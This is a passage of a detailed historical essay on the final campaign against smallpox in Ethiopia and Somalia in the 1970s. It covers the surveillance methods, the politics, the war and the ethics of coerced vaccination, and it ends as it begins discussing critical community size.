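# The end of smallpox in Ethiopia and Somalia, 1976–1977: war, nomads and holdout regions

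## Smallpox, the Horn of Africa and the state of the campaign in 1975

Smallpox was a contagious disease that infected only humans. It began with fever, followed two or three days later by a rash of pustules, and in its severe form it killed a fifth or more of unvaccinated patients. The English doctor Edward Jenner introduced vaccination in 1796, and in 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began the intensified campaign that ended the disease. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca, whose rash appeared on 26 October 1977. The infections that led to this case spread through Ethiopia and Somalia, largely among nomadic herders, while Ethiopia fought rebels at home and the two countries moved towards war.

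*Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, gives the fullest account of those years. WHO published the book, and most of its authors had run the campaign. D. A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist, headed the smallpox unit at WHO's headquarters in Geneva from 1966 to 1977. Isao Arita, a Japanese physician who had worked on smallpox in western Africa, joined the unit in 1966 and succeeded Henderson as its head. Frank Fenner, an Australian scientist, chaired the commission that certified eradication. Henderson wrote the chapters on Ethiopia and Somalia with help from Zdenek Jezek, who had served in the Somali campaign. Another 78 experts read the drafts, but the authors chose them and decided which comments to accept.

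The counts of cases and deaths are probably the most reliable part of the book, at least where field staff recorded patients one by one. The passages on motive need more care, because Henderson was on one side of the disputes he describes and none of the book's five authors is Ethiopian or Somali. This applies to his explanations of why an Ethiopian minister would not receive WHO's staff and why Somali officials kept quiet about an outbreak. Henderson does admit WHO's failings, including too few visits to Somalia in the critical months of 1976.

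### How smallpox spread and what vaccination did

Fenner's chapter *The Epidemiology of Smallpox* describes the course of an infection. The virus, called variola, usually entered through the nose, mouth or lungs and multiplied without outward signs. In European outbreaks where doctors could date the exposure exactly, fever usually began 10 to 14 days later, and in rare cases after as few as 7 days or as many as 19. To trace infections, Henderson told staff in Somalia to find out where patients had been from 7 to 17 days before they fell ill. Sores in the mouth and throat broke open at about the time the rash appeared and released virus into the saliva, so patients were most infectious during the first week of the rash and infected hardly anyone before it. The scabs that fell off later also held a lot of virus, but dried pus enclosed it, and they seldom spread the disease.

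Smallpox spread mainly through close contact. Patients in full rash used to cross India by train and bus, yet their fellow passengers hardly ever caught it. At the infectious diseases hospital in Madras, other patients lay within a few feet of the smallpox wards, but only 7 out of 130,000 appear to have caught smallpox there over ten years. The risk was far greater within households. In rural Pakistan, nearly every susceptible person who shared a compound with a patient fell ill. Recovery cleared the variola virus permanently, whereas the chickenpox virus can return long after the first illness, which lets it survive in small, isolated populations. Variola therefore had to infect someone new every two or three weeks, and a chain of transmission ended when there was no one left to infect.

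Vaccinators put live vaccinia virus, a much milder relative of variola, into the skin, where a successful dose normally left a scar. Surveyors could look for these scars to check how many people in a district had actually been vaccinated. Protection was usually complete for five years and then faded slowly. Fenner estimates that vaccination in infancy still protected most children under ten and at least half of those between ten and twenty, though no data allow an exact figure. An older practice, variolation, used material from a smallpox patient instead. It gave the recipient immunity and usually a milder illness, but anyone who caught smallpox from that recipient got the ordinary disease, so it could start new outbreaks. Families in Ethiopia still practised it in 1976.

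### The severe form and the mild form

Strains of variola differed greatly in how many people they killed. Variola major, the severe form, killed 17.4% of 23,546 recorded patients in India in 1974 and 1975, vaccinated and unvaccinated together. Variola minor, the mild form, killed 1.5% of 54,991 patients in Ethiopia between 1971 and 1976, and 0.4% of 3,022 in Somalia in 1977. Among Ethiopian patients under one year old, it killed 7.9%. A doctor could not tell the two forms apart by looking at one patient. Fenner's rule of thumb, in *Clinical Features*, was to look at the whole outbreak and suspect variola minor if nobody had died, or only about one patient in fifty.

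Variola minor, the mild form of smallpox, was in several respects harder to end than variola major, the severe form. People with variola major usually took to bed with the first fever and so met few people outside the household, but those with variola minor often stayed on their feet and could walk to market or to the next camp during the most infectious week. Fenner thinks this partly explains why variola minor outlasted variola major in Brazil, Britain and the United States. In the United States, self-sustaining spread of variola major had ended by 1926, but variola minor persisted until the late 1940s.

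Families who expected a child to recover anyway had less reason to let a stranger vaccinate the rest of the household, and governments reasoned similarly. In *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, Henderson names the mildness of the disease and opposition from malaria programme staff as the two main reasons for the Ethiopian government's limited support before 1975. Somali health workers in some areas used "true smallpox" only for severe cases. They called the mild ones "alastrim" and often did not report them.

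Mild cases also left little trace. Variola major left permanent pits in the faces of 65–80% of survivors, so epidemiologists could use these scars to estimate how many cases had gone unreported. In the Nigerian city of Kano, a survey of children's faces produced an estimate of 34,500 cases over fifteen years, compared with 2,805 in the official returns. The method did not work well for variola minor. J. P. Marsden, who described 13,686 cases in London between 1928 and 1934, found pitted scars in only 0.7%. On darker skin, pale spots sometimes lasted several months before disappearing, so a search team that came a year late might see no marks.

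Variola minor, the mild form, had some biological disadvantages. Patients with a slight rash gave off less virus than patients with a severe one, and the vaccine worked at least as well against variola minor as against variola major. Only 2 of Marsden's patients had evidence of a successful vaccination in the previous five years, and a Brazilian study found the vaccine 94% effective however long ago people had received it. The disease was hard to eliminate mostly because people who had it moved about, and their neighbours and governments had little cause to worry.

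### From mass vaccination to surveillance and containment

The plan in 1967 was to vaccinate whole populations for two or three years, until a country had fewer than 5 cases a year per 100,000 people, and then to deal with the remaining outbreaks one at a time. J. M. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, describes how mobile teams in western Africa went from village to village, gathered people at collection points and vaccinated them with jet injector guns.

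The plan changed because equipment arrived late in eastern Nigeria, as Henderson recounted in a 1976 speech that appears in the Lasker Foundation's *World Health Organization*. William Foege, an American doctor advising the programme there, had too little equipment to begin a mass campaign, so he set up a reporting system while he waited for the rest. When staff learned of a case, they isolated the patient, vaccinated the patient's contacts and then the village, and looked for the person who had passed on the infection so that they could do the same there. By the time the supplies arrived, Foege could find no smallpox, although fewer than half the people in the region had a vaccination scar.

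This was not a controlled trial, and the immunity that many people already had must have helped. But programmes elsewhere in western Africa, and then in Indonesia and Brazil, had the same experience, and the way smallpox spread helps explain why. One patient usually infected no more than two to five others, most of them close by, and about two weeks passed before those people fell ill. A team that arrived promptly could vaccinate a ring of people around the outbreak before the next patients became infectious. WHO later called the method surveillance and containment, and gave it first priority.

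Containment fails if surveillance is poor, as northern India showed. Uttar Pradesh had been reporting 100 to 300 cases a week. In October 1973 health workers made the first systematic search of the state and found more than 7,000, even though a later check showed that they had visited only half the villages they claimed to have searched. After that the Indian programme searched house by house, paid rewards for reports of cases, hired guards to keep patients indoors, and listed and vaccinated everybody within a mile of an infected village. Searchers in many countries carried a photograph of a smallpox patient and asked people whether they had seen a rash like it. Ethiopia's version showed an Ethiopian with variola minor, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. From July 1974 WHO measured progress by counting infected villages. A village stayed on the list until six weeks had passed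 since its last case and an epidemiologist had searched it again.

### The campaign in October 1975

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, first resolved to eradicate smallpox in 1959, after a Soviet proposal, but for the next seven years outside assistance came to less than $100,000 a year. The intensified programme, which began in January 1967, had about $2.5 million a year and a ten-year target for eradication. Countries reported 131,000 cases in 1967, but health services were reporting only about one case in a hundred, so the true number was probably 10 to 15 million.

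Henderson's speech put the number of countries with endemic smallpox that year at 33, whereas Fenner and colleagues later gave 31. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* explains that WHO had at first listed Lesotho and Swaziland by mistake, which would account for the difference. By the end of 1971 the number had fallen to nine. Pakistan had its last case in October 1974, Nepal in April 1975 and India in May 1975.

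Bangladesh came close to success and then lost ground. In late 1974 it had 91 infected villages, nearly all in a famine area, and hungry people leaving that area carried the disease in every direction. In January 1975 the government bulldozed the capital's slums without warning, displacing half a million people. By late April there were 1,280 infected villages. Surveillance and containment works best when an outbreak stays where the team found it, but the people at risk had scattered across the country. A larger programme nevertheless brought the epidemic under control within months. On 16 October 1975 Rahima Banu, a three-year-old girl on Bhola Island, became the last known person in the world to fall ill with naturally acquired variola major.

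Ethiopia was now the only country where WHO knew of endemic smallpox. Its programme had started in 1971, later than any other, and the yearly count had fallen from 26,329 cases that year to 3,935 in 1975. The central highland provinces accounted for 2,885 of the 1975 cases, while the four south-eastern provinces had only 525. The south-eastern provinces included the Ogaden, a desert inhabited mainly by Somali-speaking herders. Ethiopian staff gave the Ogaden little priority until 1976, so the figure is a poor guide to how much smallpox there was in the desert. With Asia clear of the disease, WHO could move people and money to Ethiopia, and its spending there rose from about $0.7 million in 1974 to $4.1 million in 1976.

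### The land, the people and the approach of war

Ethiopia had about 25.5 million people in 1970, most of them in small clusters of huts scattered over highlands 1,500 to 3,000 metres above sea level. Ravines divide the highlands, and rain stopped travel through much of the area from June to September. More than 85% of the population lived over 30 kilometres from an all-weather road. For 40% of Ethiopians, the nearest clinic or hospital was a journey of three days or more. The country's peoples spoke some 70 languages and dialects, and a vaccinator might need a chain of two or three interpreters to ask a villager about a rash. The highlands drop in the east to two deserts, the Danakil and, further south, the Ogaden.

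Somalia was much smaller, with 3.1 million people in 1975, about half of them nomads who herded camels, cattle, sheep and goats. Large parts of the country had only one or two people per square kilometre. The settled population lived mainly on the coast, along the roads and in the farmland of the south. The capital, Mogadishu, was by far the largest town, with 450,000 inhabitants. Somalia had better roads and health services than Ethiopia, but few nomads had been vaccinated. Northern herders spent the dry season around deep wells in Somalia and moved to grazing land in Ethiopia with the rains, between March and June. Many southern herders crossed into Kenya.

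Most of these borders were unmarked, and the herders could carry smallpox across them in either direction. WHO's reports in the CDC's *Smallpox Surveillance* (1978) therefore treat Ethiopia, Somalia, Kenya and the territory of Djibouti as one epidemiological unit, joined by the Ogaden.

The governments on either side of the desert disagreed about who should own it. Somalia had become independent in 1960, when a British protectorate and a former Italian colony united, and its leaders wanted to bring all Somali-speaking people into one state. Ethiopia's last known case of smallpox, in August 1976, came before the open war between the two countries, and Somalia's last case came in the middle of it. Henderson's chapters, chiefly *Somalia and Djibouti*, supply most of the political background up to July 1977:

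- 1969: A military coup in Somalia brings a Supreme Revolutionary Council to power.
- Early 1970s: Somali-speaking opponents of Ethiopian rule in the Ogaden form the Western Somalia Liberation Front. It opens an office in Mogadishu and trains fighters in Somalia near the border.
- 1974: A revolution overthrows Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia. The new government abolishes feudal land tenure, a long revolt in the northern province of Eritrea grows fiercer, and sporadic fighting breaks out in the Ogaden.
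- 1976 to mid-1977: The guerrilla war in the Ogaden intensifies. In one province it holds up the search for smallpox until August 1976.
- July 1977: The Somali army invades and occupies the Ethiopian Ogaden. Tens of thousands of refugees flee into Somalia and Djibouti, which has become independent from France the same year.
- March 1978: Ethiopian troops, with Soviet arms and Cuban soldiers, recover the Ogaden and the Somali army withdraws. Guerrilla attacks continue.

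## Working where the government refused or did not reach: Ethiopia, 1967–1976

WHO worked in a country only if its government asked. Ethiopia did not ask until almost three years after the intensified programme began in 1967. Even after the Emperor agreed to a programme, much of the country was beyond his officials' reach.

### A minister refuses and the Emperor agrees

From 1967 WHO repeatedly asked to send staff to Addis Ababa to discuss a possible smallpox programme, but the government declined every time. Its officials said they had already committed too much to malaria eradication, which cost more than $8 million a year, most of it foreign aid, and employed 8,000 people in about a third of the country. They assumed that a second eradication programme would cost as much as the first. In *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, Henderson calls this worry understandable but mistaken, since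 smallpox eradication needed far less money and far fewer people. He had hoped that the malaria workers would look for smallpox and vaccinate people during their existing house-to-house rounds.

WHO's staff learned only gradually why the Minister of Health would not talk to them. The American adviser to the malaria programme and his Ethiopian counterpart had told the minister that a smallpox campaign would fatally weaken their own, which was making little progress, and had advised him not to receive WHO's smallpox staff. Henderson and his colleagues argued their case in Geneva and Washington without success. They then turned to George Lythcott, senior adviser to the smallpox programme that the United States was funding in western and central Africa. Lythcott had an invitation to speak at a meeting of African governments in Addis Ababa and planned to see Ethiopian officials informally there.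 American officials cancelled the trip without explanation shortly before he was due to leave.

The minister may also have had his own reasons. Ethiopia had fewer than 400 physicians and reported 197 cases of smallpox in 1969, so a second eradication campaign was hard to justify on the official figures. A summary of the campaign on Land Portal states that the government contested the presence of smallpox in the country. That is hard to reconcile with the cases the government was reporting, but it would be consistent with a ministry that did not think smallpox was serious enough to need a programme.

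In October 1969, while the minister was abroad, a subordinate unexpectedly sent a favourable answer. Henderson and Ehsan Shafa, WHO's regional smallpox adviser, flew to Addis Ababa at once. The minister was displeased to find them there when he returned, but he gave them two weeks to write a plan. They consulted, among others, Kurt Weithaler, an Austrian doctor who ran the Imperial Guard's hospital, sat on the minister's advisory board and was a friend of Emperor Haile Selassie. The minister received the draft on a Saturday, showed little interest, and was to decide on the Monday. In the meantime Weithaler, without telling the WHO team, took the plan to the Emperor, who approved it and ordered the minister to support it.

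The programme had been approved over the minister's head, and his ministry gave it little help. The ministry lent about 20 health workers and paid their salaries, while WHO paid for nearly everything else. The malaria programme kept a large pool of reserve vehicles south of Addis Ababa, and when the smallpox staff asked to borrow some, the vehicles disappeared. Officials said they were all in use, but staff later learned that they had gone to a depot in a remote desert area. Because Ethiopia had so few trained people, Weithaler became head of the new programme with full executive authority, which was unusual for a WHO employee. The government became somewhat more helpful after March 1971, when an Ethiopian cattle herder started an outbreak of 46 cases in Kenya and neighbouring countries grew alarmed.

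### What 39 people found in 1971

In mid-January 1971, 39 field staff set out with six Land Rovers: two WHO advisers, 21 Ethiopian health officers and sanitarians (health workers broadly trained in public health), and 16 American Peace Corps volunteers. Ciro de Quadros, an epidemiologist who had worked on smallpox in his native Brazil, organised the search. According to Land Portal, Ethiopia was the first country to rely on surveillance and containment from the first day of its campaign. With so few staff for 25 million people, the campaign could hardly have done anything else, although it did vaccinate whole towns when the rains kept staff out of the countryside.

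The programme concentrated its people and vehicles in four south-western provinces. These bordered Sudan and had better health services than most, and people there generally welcomed vaccination. Most other provinces received a single sanitarian, who travelled by bus, by mule or on foot. In 1969 Henderson and Shafa had asked health workers around the country about smallpox and come away hoping it was uncommon in rural areas. But the teams found 278 cases in their first two weeks, 1,493 in February and 3,434 in March. By then Ethiopia accounted for about half the cases reported worldwide.

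Vincent Radke, one of the volunteers, had planned to show a photograph of a smallpox patient in every classroom of a school in Kefa province, but pupils in the first room named so many infected villages that he left at once to investigate. In some areas, Radke and his colleagues stopped trying to contain the disease village by village and instead looked for the outer edge of the epidemic and vaccinated the people living there, as firefighters clear the ground around a forest fire.

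Henderson did not believe the numbers and cabled a warning against counting rumours. Weithaler and de Quadros replied indignantly that their staff had seen every patient. The teams filled in a form for each infected household with the name, age, sex and vaccination history of everyone who lived there, and they reported only the cases on those forms. By the end of June they had documented 13,447 cases, more than India had recorded in all of the previous year.

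Ethiopia reported 722 smallpox cases in 1970 and 26,329 in 1971. Most of the increase must have come from more thorough searching. Even so, the teams recorded cases in fewer than a third of the country's 539 subdistricts in either half of 1971, and more than half of the total came from the provinces with the best reporting. Henderson told a Lasker Foundation audience in 1976 that he doubted staff had recorded more than one case in ten. His guess implies that a quarter of a million people or more may have caught smallpox in Ethiopia in 1971.

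The later decline is easier to trust, because the number of cases fell while the number of people searching rose. The yearly counts in *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen* also show where the disease held out:

| Area | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (Eritrea, Tigray) | 1,751 | 760 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Central highlands (Gojam, Gonder, Welo) | 4,872 | 5,745 | 2,409 | 3,125 | 2,885 | 597 |
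| South-west | 13,019 | 4,767 | 317 | 73 | 1 | 0 |
| Shewa, including Addis Ababa | 1,884 | 1,065 | 1,034 | 320 | 524 | 0 |
| South-east, including the Ogaden | 4,803 | 4,662 | 1,634 | 891 | 525 | 318 |
| Ethiopia | 26,329 | 16,999 | 5,414 | 4,439 | 3,935 | 915 |

### How the teams searched

By 1973 most provinces had two teams, each responsible for 500,000 to 2 million people. Each team had two workers, because a village leader could usually find room for two guests. The team leader first drew a map, since the printed ones were incomplete and often wrong, and then planned a tour that would bring the team regularly to every district, or *awraja*. A tour of one mountain district could take three or four weeks on foot. A driver dropped the team where the road ended and collected it at an agreed place two to four weeks later. Interviewed for *Death of Smallpox Holds Clues to Stop Viral Killers*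 (Berger, 2010), de Quadros described a 26-day walk along the Sudanese border to trace one outbreak.

The team first visited district and subdistrict officials. These officials rarely knew of any smallpox, but the team needed their letters to persuade village leaders to provide food, lodging and help. Peace Corps Worldwide's review of *Eradicating Smallpox in Ethiopia*, a collection of volunteers' memoirs, mentions how long it took to get these letters with the right purple stamps. Some volunteers also carried a copy of a letter from the Emperor.

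The team got its useful answers from ordinary people, by showing its photograph at every market, school, clinic and church it could reach. Most people at a weekly market lived within three hours' walk, but a few had walked for three days, so the team could learn about a large area in one morning. Villages held their markets on different days, and the team planned its route around them. Sunday services at the Coptic churches drew people from up to 15 kilometres away.

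In June 1972 the programme tested the method in a mountainous district of 275,000 people that had reported no cases for six months. James Siemon, a volunteer, searched it for 14 days with one vaccinator, mostly on foot. Officials, village leaders and health workers all said they knew of no smallpox. But five people, at three markets and two schools, independently described the same small outbreak, two to nine hours' walk away. Siemon found eight cases in three households there and traced the infection to another province. Follow-up surveys found no other outbreak in the district. The Peace Corps, in a history based largely on former volunteers' memories, reports nine cases and attributes at least seven to variolation.

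The result was encouraging because two people had found eight patients among 275,000 inhabitants in two weeks. It also showed that a lack of official reports was weak evidence that smallpox was absent. But this was one test in one district, and the surveys that confirmed the result would have had trouble finding an outbreak among people who avoided markets and strangers.

The teams were better at finding outbreaks than at containing them. They had too few people to stay, so they vaccinated those living nearby and moved on. That left nobody to keep the patient at home or to vaccinate returning relatives and later visitors. Some outbreaks went on for weeks after the team had left, and some spread to other villages.

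### Why the highlands came before the desert

By the end of 1973 six provinces were free of smallpox, and five provinces accounted for nine-tenths of the year's cases. The worst were Gojam, Gonder and Welo in the central highlands, where mountains, insecurity and refusal all hindered the work. Most of the people there were Amharas, many of whom preferred variolation, and neither priests nor chiefs could change their minds. Some accepted vaccine only on the wrist, where variolators put their material. Others wanted it only from a jet injector, or only after the team had treated them for something else. It often took weeks to vaccinate half of an infected village. But in much of the south, people left notes along the trails asking teams to come and reported imaginary outbreaks to attract them.

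Late in 1973 drought and famine killed an estimated 200,000 people in the east and north-east. Nomads moved up into the highlands, and villagers left infected parts of Welo for provinces that had been free of smallpox. Monthly cases, which had fallen to 71 in September, rose to 542 in November. WHO could send little extra money because it was giving priority to fighting variola major in India and Bangladesh.

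Because it had so few people, the programme sent its best staff to the highlands, which had most of the known cases. Experience in other countries supported this choice. Once health workers had cleared smallpox from the towns and denser rural areas, it tended to die out by itself in remote, thinly settled ones. In 1974 few of the programme's staff in Ethiopia believed that smallpox could survive for long among desert nomads.

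Reports from the Ogaden seemed to support this. Staff there guessed that no more than 300,000 people were at risk, a third of them along a river that vehicles could reach, and WHO's epidemiologist estimated that at least 60% were protected. In July 1975 the two south-eastern provinces of Hararge and Bale had only 7 of the country's 131 known active outbreaks, while Gojam had 79. Henderson visited the Ogaden in February 1976 and saw that these figures were unreliable. Near the Somali border he found an unguarded hut for smallpox patients in the middle of a nomad camp. People from the camp went in and out, and many of those living around the hut had never been vaccinated. At another camp, two people had caught smallpox in the physician's office from patients he had called out of isolation to examine.

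When a proper search began that spring, staff found far less immunity than the records showed. Smallpox had kept moving between nomadic bands and the farmers along the Shebele river, and it did not die out on its own in the desert as it had in other remote areas. Henderson concedes that earlier attention to the Ogaden would have yielded "rich dividends". The decision was defensible in 1973, and I think most epidemiologists would have agreed, but nobody re-examined it for more than two years because the people responsible for looking for smallpox in the desert expected to find little there.

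### Working across the lines of a civil war

Eritrea had its last endemic smallpox case in December 1972, although separatists were fighting the government there and officials could not enter large areas. Time's *ETHIOPIA*, a report on the revolt, described some 3,000 fighters who moved freely through the countryside without controlling it, while the government kept most of the province under military rule. The smallpox programme had one man there, a sanitarian named Tadesse Fissehaye. Himself Eritrean, he contacted the dissident groups, explained his work and obtained their cooperation. After that he could usually travel wherever there was an outbreak. He contained 65 outbreaks in 1971 and 10 in 1972.

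His timing also helped, because the war in Eritrea later grew much worse and would have made the same work far more difficult. In neighbouring Tigray another lone sanitarian, Worku Gebre Selassie, also found out whose permission counted in his province. He reached the same result by the opposite route, winning over the provincial governor, who told officials everywhere to help.

Neighbouring countries also helped, with Ethiopia's approval. In early 1974 the French territory that later became Djibouti sent 46 people with 20 vehicles and three helicopters. They searched up to 300 kilometres inside Ethiopia for six weeks. Kenyan teams worked in the districts along their own border. Twelve Sudanese spent two months crossing 250 kilometres of western Gojam, building bridges and cutting a path for their Land Rovers. They brought blankets to sell where nobody accepted Sudanese money. They vaccinated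 about 20,000 people and found no smallpox in the district, which Ethiopian staff had been unable to search.

The revolution of 1974 could easily have ended the programme. In an article reprinted in part in PAHO's *Immunization Newsletter* (2014), de Quadros recalled that every other United Nations operation in the country stopped. The smallpox staff received permission to stay, and as foreign volunteers left, Ethiopians took over more of the senior posts. De Quadros considered this the programme's best phase. In 1975 the new government sent 60,000 students into the villages to teach reading, and let some of them work on smallpox in the areas where they had grown up. Later that year the programme used WHO money to hire about 1,200 temporary local workers. Workers whom the rebels knew could sometimes search places closed to everyone else.

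The United States provided $220,000 to lease two helicopters, and from November 1974 they carried teams into the least accessible parts of the highlands and picked them up 7 to 10 days later. Flying cost about $250 an hour. In the thin air of the plateau a helicopter could lift only three people, and lorries had to bring drums of fuel to depots within its short range. Where villagers refused vaccination, the pilots flew in officials to argue with them. Staff met less resistance than before, which they attributed partly to the impression the helicopters made. They also found fewer outbreaks than they had expected, so the flights were useful partly for ruling out outbreaks.

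Some people attacked the helicopters, though nobody died in these attacks. A hand grenade destroyed one helicopter soon after a team had landed, and a bullet through the fuel line brought down another. De Quadros remembered a priest who threw a grenade to defend his village against heretics. According to the Peace Corps, some villagers thought the helicopters were bringing back the Italians, who had occupied the country a generation earlier.

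Henderson records that armed groups once killed two Ethiopian vaccinators. He also describes dissidents in Gojam killing one worker and capturing a second, whom they presumably killed too. These may be two accounts of the same event. In the Ogaden, armed men kidnapped staff and WHO advisers, as they did again in 1977, and took nine vehicles across the border to Somalia. But the Somali guerrillas protected the teams more often than they obstructed them. They once warned a team to leave a town they were about to attack, and the shooting started as the team's helicopter took off. On other occasions they killed the people inside a town's government buildings but left its smallpox camp alone.

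### The Blue Nile gorge

The Blue Nile gorge, on the southern border of Gojam, takes at least two days to cross. Many of its inhabitants were hostile to strangers, and teams often needed an armed escort to enter. For much of 1974 and 1975 they could not enter at all. Four neighbouring subdistricts in and around the gorge were heavily infected, and people kept carrying smallpox out of them.

The teams fell back on searching and vaccinating around the rim. They had some hope of success because smallpox in Ethiopia usually spread over short distances. Of the 4,565 outbreaks whose source staff had identified, 87% began with an infection in the same subdistrict, and only about one in twenty came from another district. Short journeys are easier to trace than long ones, so the true share of distant infections was probably higher, but a belt of vaccinated people could still be expected to stop most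 infections coming out of the gorge. Some still got through, because many people on the rim refused vaccination.

It was also hard to find out what was happening inside these areas. When rumours of smallpox came from a village whose people had reportedly killed the members of a German expedition, a schoolboy with relatives there offered to go. He played with the local children and came back with scabs from a child who had recently had a rash, which a laboratory confirmed was smallpox.

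The most serious failure was in Gonder province, where staff detected no cases between July and December 1975. They did not declare the province free of smallpox, because they knew how much of it they had been unable to search. In January 1976 fighting eased in a district in the gorge that had been closed for nearly a year, and teams entered and found smallpox still spreading. When they widened the search, they found another 24 outbreaks, with 140 cases, 120 kilometres to the north, where a travelling musician had brought the infection from the gorge in December.

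### Guards, grain and consent

Armed civil guards accompanied the teams that finally cleared the infected parts of Gojam and Gonder. According to Henderson's chapter, the guards made it possible for the staff to work. They also made it harder for villagers to refuse vaccination, and field workers recalled that some of their colleagues exploited this.

Scott Porterfield, a volunteer from 1971 to 1973, told the Peace Corps that some health workers used soldiers to vaccinate people by force. He once saw a soldier break a man's foot with a rifle. Porterfield was appalled and began learning local customs, believing that people who trusted him would let him vaccinate them. Another volunteer, Alan Schnur, described long evenings of food and coffee in village houses that served the same purpose. Porterfield's account shows that coercion began under the Emperor, before the programme was in a hurry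 to finish, but his service ended before the revolution, so it is not evidence of how the guards behaved in 1976.

Teams also used food and medicine as leverage. During the famine in Welo, the volunteer Robert Steinglass gave relief grain to people who agreed to vaccination. He and his Ethiopian colleagues vaccinated about 1,000 people a day, and he estimated that they would have managed 20 a day without the grain. This was gentler than physical force, but starving families could hardly refuse. Other teams gave malaria medicine and cholera vaccine only to people who accepted smallpox vaccine first.

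One argument for pressing people who refused vaccination is that anyone left unvaccinated near an outbreak could catch smallpox and pass it to others, and the campaign could not end while that continued. But these people faced a mild disease and already had a method of protection they trusted. Force could also damage the search for cases, which depended on strangers at markets volunteering what they knew. Families in many areas hid very young children with smallpox from investigators. Henderson does not connect this with coercion, but frightened parents had an obvious reason to do it.

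After 1974 the government let the programme's aircraft fly only with an army officer on board. According to PAHO, de Quadros welcomed the arrangement because the officers spoke the local languages and could interpret. In areas at war with the central government, however, this meant that one of that government's soldiers asked villagers about smallpox. All of this testimony comes from the vaccinators' side and does not show how often people consented freely.

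The risks were also unequal. WHO and the Peace Corps disagreed about the growing danger to field workers in 1974 and 1975, according to Peace Corps Worldwide's notice of *Needle in a Haystack*, a 2023 memoir by the former volunteer Benjamin Crabtree. After the United States and Austria withdrew their volunteers in 1975, Ethiopians did most of the work in the dangerous areas, and the vaccinators who were killed were Ethiopian.

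### The last outbreaks

Early in 1976 the programme had more people and aircraft than its managers could handle. Helicopters were flying 8 to 10 hours a day, beyond the safety limit, supplies arrived late, and payments to temporary staff were disorganized. Inexperienced workers in northern Hararge had reported five outbreaks of chickenpox as smallpox. On 5 March WHO and the government put the infected provinces under a special task force. Yemane Tekeste, an Ethiopian health officer, directed the programme and de Quadros chaired the task force, with separate managers for helicopters and money. Weithaler took charge of the provinces already free of smallpox. The Ogaden finally got its own leaders, Tesfaye Temelso and the WHO epidemiologist Bert van Ramshorst, and more than 200 locally recruited searchers.

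Money nearly ran out at the same time. In February Henderson had warned that WHO could not pay for the Ethiopian programme beyond April or May. The United States contributed $3 million in May. From 1969 to 1979 WHO spent $13.5 million in Ethiopia, the Ethiopian government spent $1.4 million, and four other governments spent a further $1.4 million directly. The total was about 57 cents per inhabitant. Land Portal gives a lower total of about $14.3 million, perhaps because it counts different contributions. WHO spent only $3.9 million of its share before 1976. It spent another $5.5 million between 1977 and 1979, after the last case, when the main task was to make sure there were no more.

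Gojam had its last case at the end of March. In Gonder, teams found the last highland outbreak on 29 June, and the last highland patient fell ill on 5 July. Henderson said in a speech to the Lasker Foundation that 144 villages were infected in early July, whereas the official history records 35 active outbreaks at the end of June. The larger figure may include villages where smallpox had already stopped but a final check was still pending.

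The Shebele river flooded in the Ogaden that summer and washed away roads and landing strips. Fighting kept the teams out of southern Bale until the middle of July. On 22 July one team reached Dimo, a small nomad settlement two and a half days' walk from the nearest market, and found an outbreak that had begun on 5 June. The team started vaccinating at once. Sixteen people fell ill, and nine of them had undergone variolation, which may have caused more than half of the cases. The last to fall ill was Amina Salat, a three-year-old girl whose illness began on 9 August. She had received both variolation and vaccine while already incubating the disease.

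Searchers kept looking through August and September and found no more cases. WHO planned a press conference for the end of October, and television crews flew to Dimo to film the girl everyone believed was the world's last smallpox patient. But in late September, Somalia reported cases in Mogadishu.

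## Why smallpox persisted among small groups of nomads

Nobody had expected Somalia to be the last country with smallpox. Staff there, like their Ethiopian colleagues, believed that the disease could not last among desert nomads, because a patient would meet so few people that most chains of infection would soon end. In *Somalia and Djibouti*, Henderson puts this belief first among the mistakes that led to the 1977 epidemic.

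### Why the desert seemed safe

Somalia's own record was the main evidence. The country reported 221 cases in 1962 but only two between 1963 and 1971, both in 1966. Endemic transmission had apparently stopped, and vaccination could hardly have been the reason. Somalia had no national campaign before 1969, and in most years its health workers vaccinated only 20,000 to 50,000 people, mainly townspeople who needed a certificate to travel. They reached 194,000 in a special campaign in 1966, but a study the following year found that only 14% of first vaccinations had taken. When a WHO doctor looked for vaccination scars in the countryside in 1967, practically no settled children under eight had one, and nomads must have had even less protection.

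Smallpox had also faded out across the Red Sea. In 1965 there were 24 cases of variola minor in the sparsely populated east of what became Democratic Yemen, and the disease seems to have died out there on its own. Neighbouring Yemen had its last known cases in 1969, just before mass vaccination began. In *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, however, Henderson attributes the disappearance of smallpox from Yemen to immunity from variolation and from a large epidemic between 1957 and 1963, so Yemen is weak evidence that smallpox dies out where people live far apart.

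The belief also fitted WHO's experience in Asia, where the number of unvaccinated people per square kilometre was a good guide to how hard it would be to clear an area of smallpox. Matlab, a rural area in what is now Bangladesh, had 582 people per square kilometre. Vaccinators had reached 81% of them by 1967, but this left 112 unvaccinated people per square kilometre, and at least 119 people in Matlab caught smallpox that year. By this measure, a desert with two people per square kilometre would be more than fifty times safer, even if nobody there had been vaccinated.

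Average population density is misleading here because it spreads people over land where nobody lived. Somali herders camped in groups of three or four families and watered their animals at the same wells. Most Somalis lived outside the empty desert. Of the country's 3.1 million people, about 1.5 million lived in the most populated parts of the south and 900,000 in those of the north, leaving only some 700,000 everywhere else.

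The quiet years may also have occurred because smallpox seldom reached the southern herders, although Henderson thought that the scattering of the population was the only reasonable explanation. Smallpox spread from Ethiopia's highlands into the southern Ogaden in 1974, and nine of the 11 cases that Somalia reported that year were in the south. Surveys of facial pockmarks in 1978 indicated that most southern nomads had seen no large outbreak since 1938. Variola minor seldom leaves pockmarks, so the surveys could have missed a mild epidemic. But in 1977 a third of the patients of known age were 20 or older, as one would expect where few adults had encountered the disease before. If smallpox had rarely reached these nomads, the quiet years were weak evidence of how far it would spread among them once it did.

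### What critical community size predicts

The critical community size is the smallest population in which an infection can persist without being reintroduced from outside. In a smaller population, the infection uses up susceptible people faster than births replace them, and the last chain of transmission eventually ends by chance. For measles, the standard example, the threshold is a few hundred thousand people. That figure does not apply directly to smallpox, which spread less readily and took longer to pass from one person to the next.

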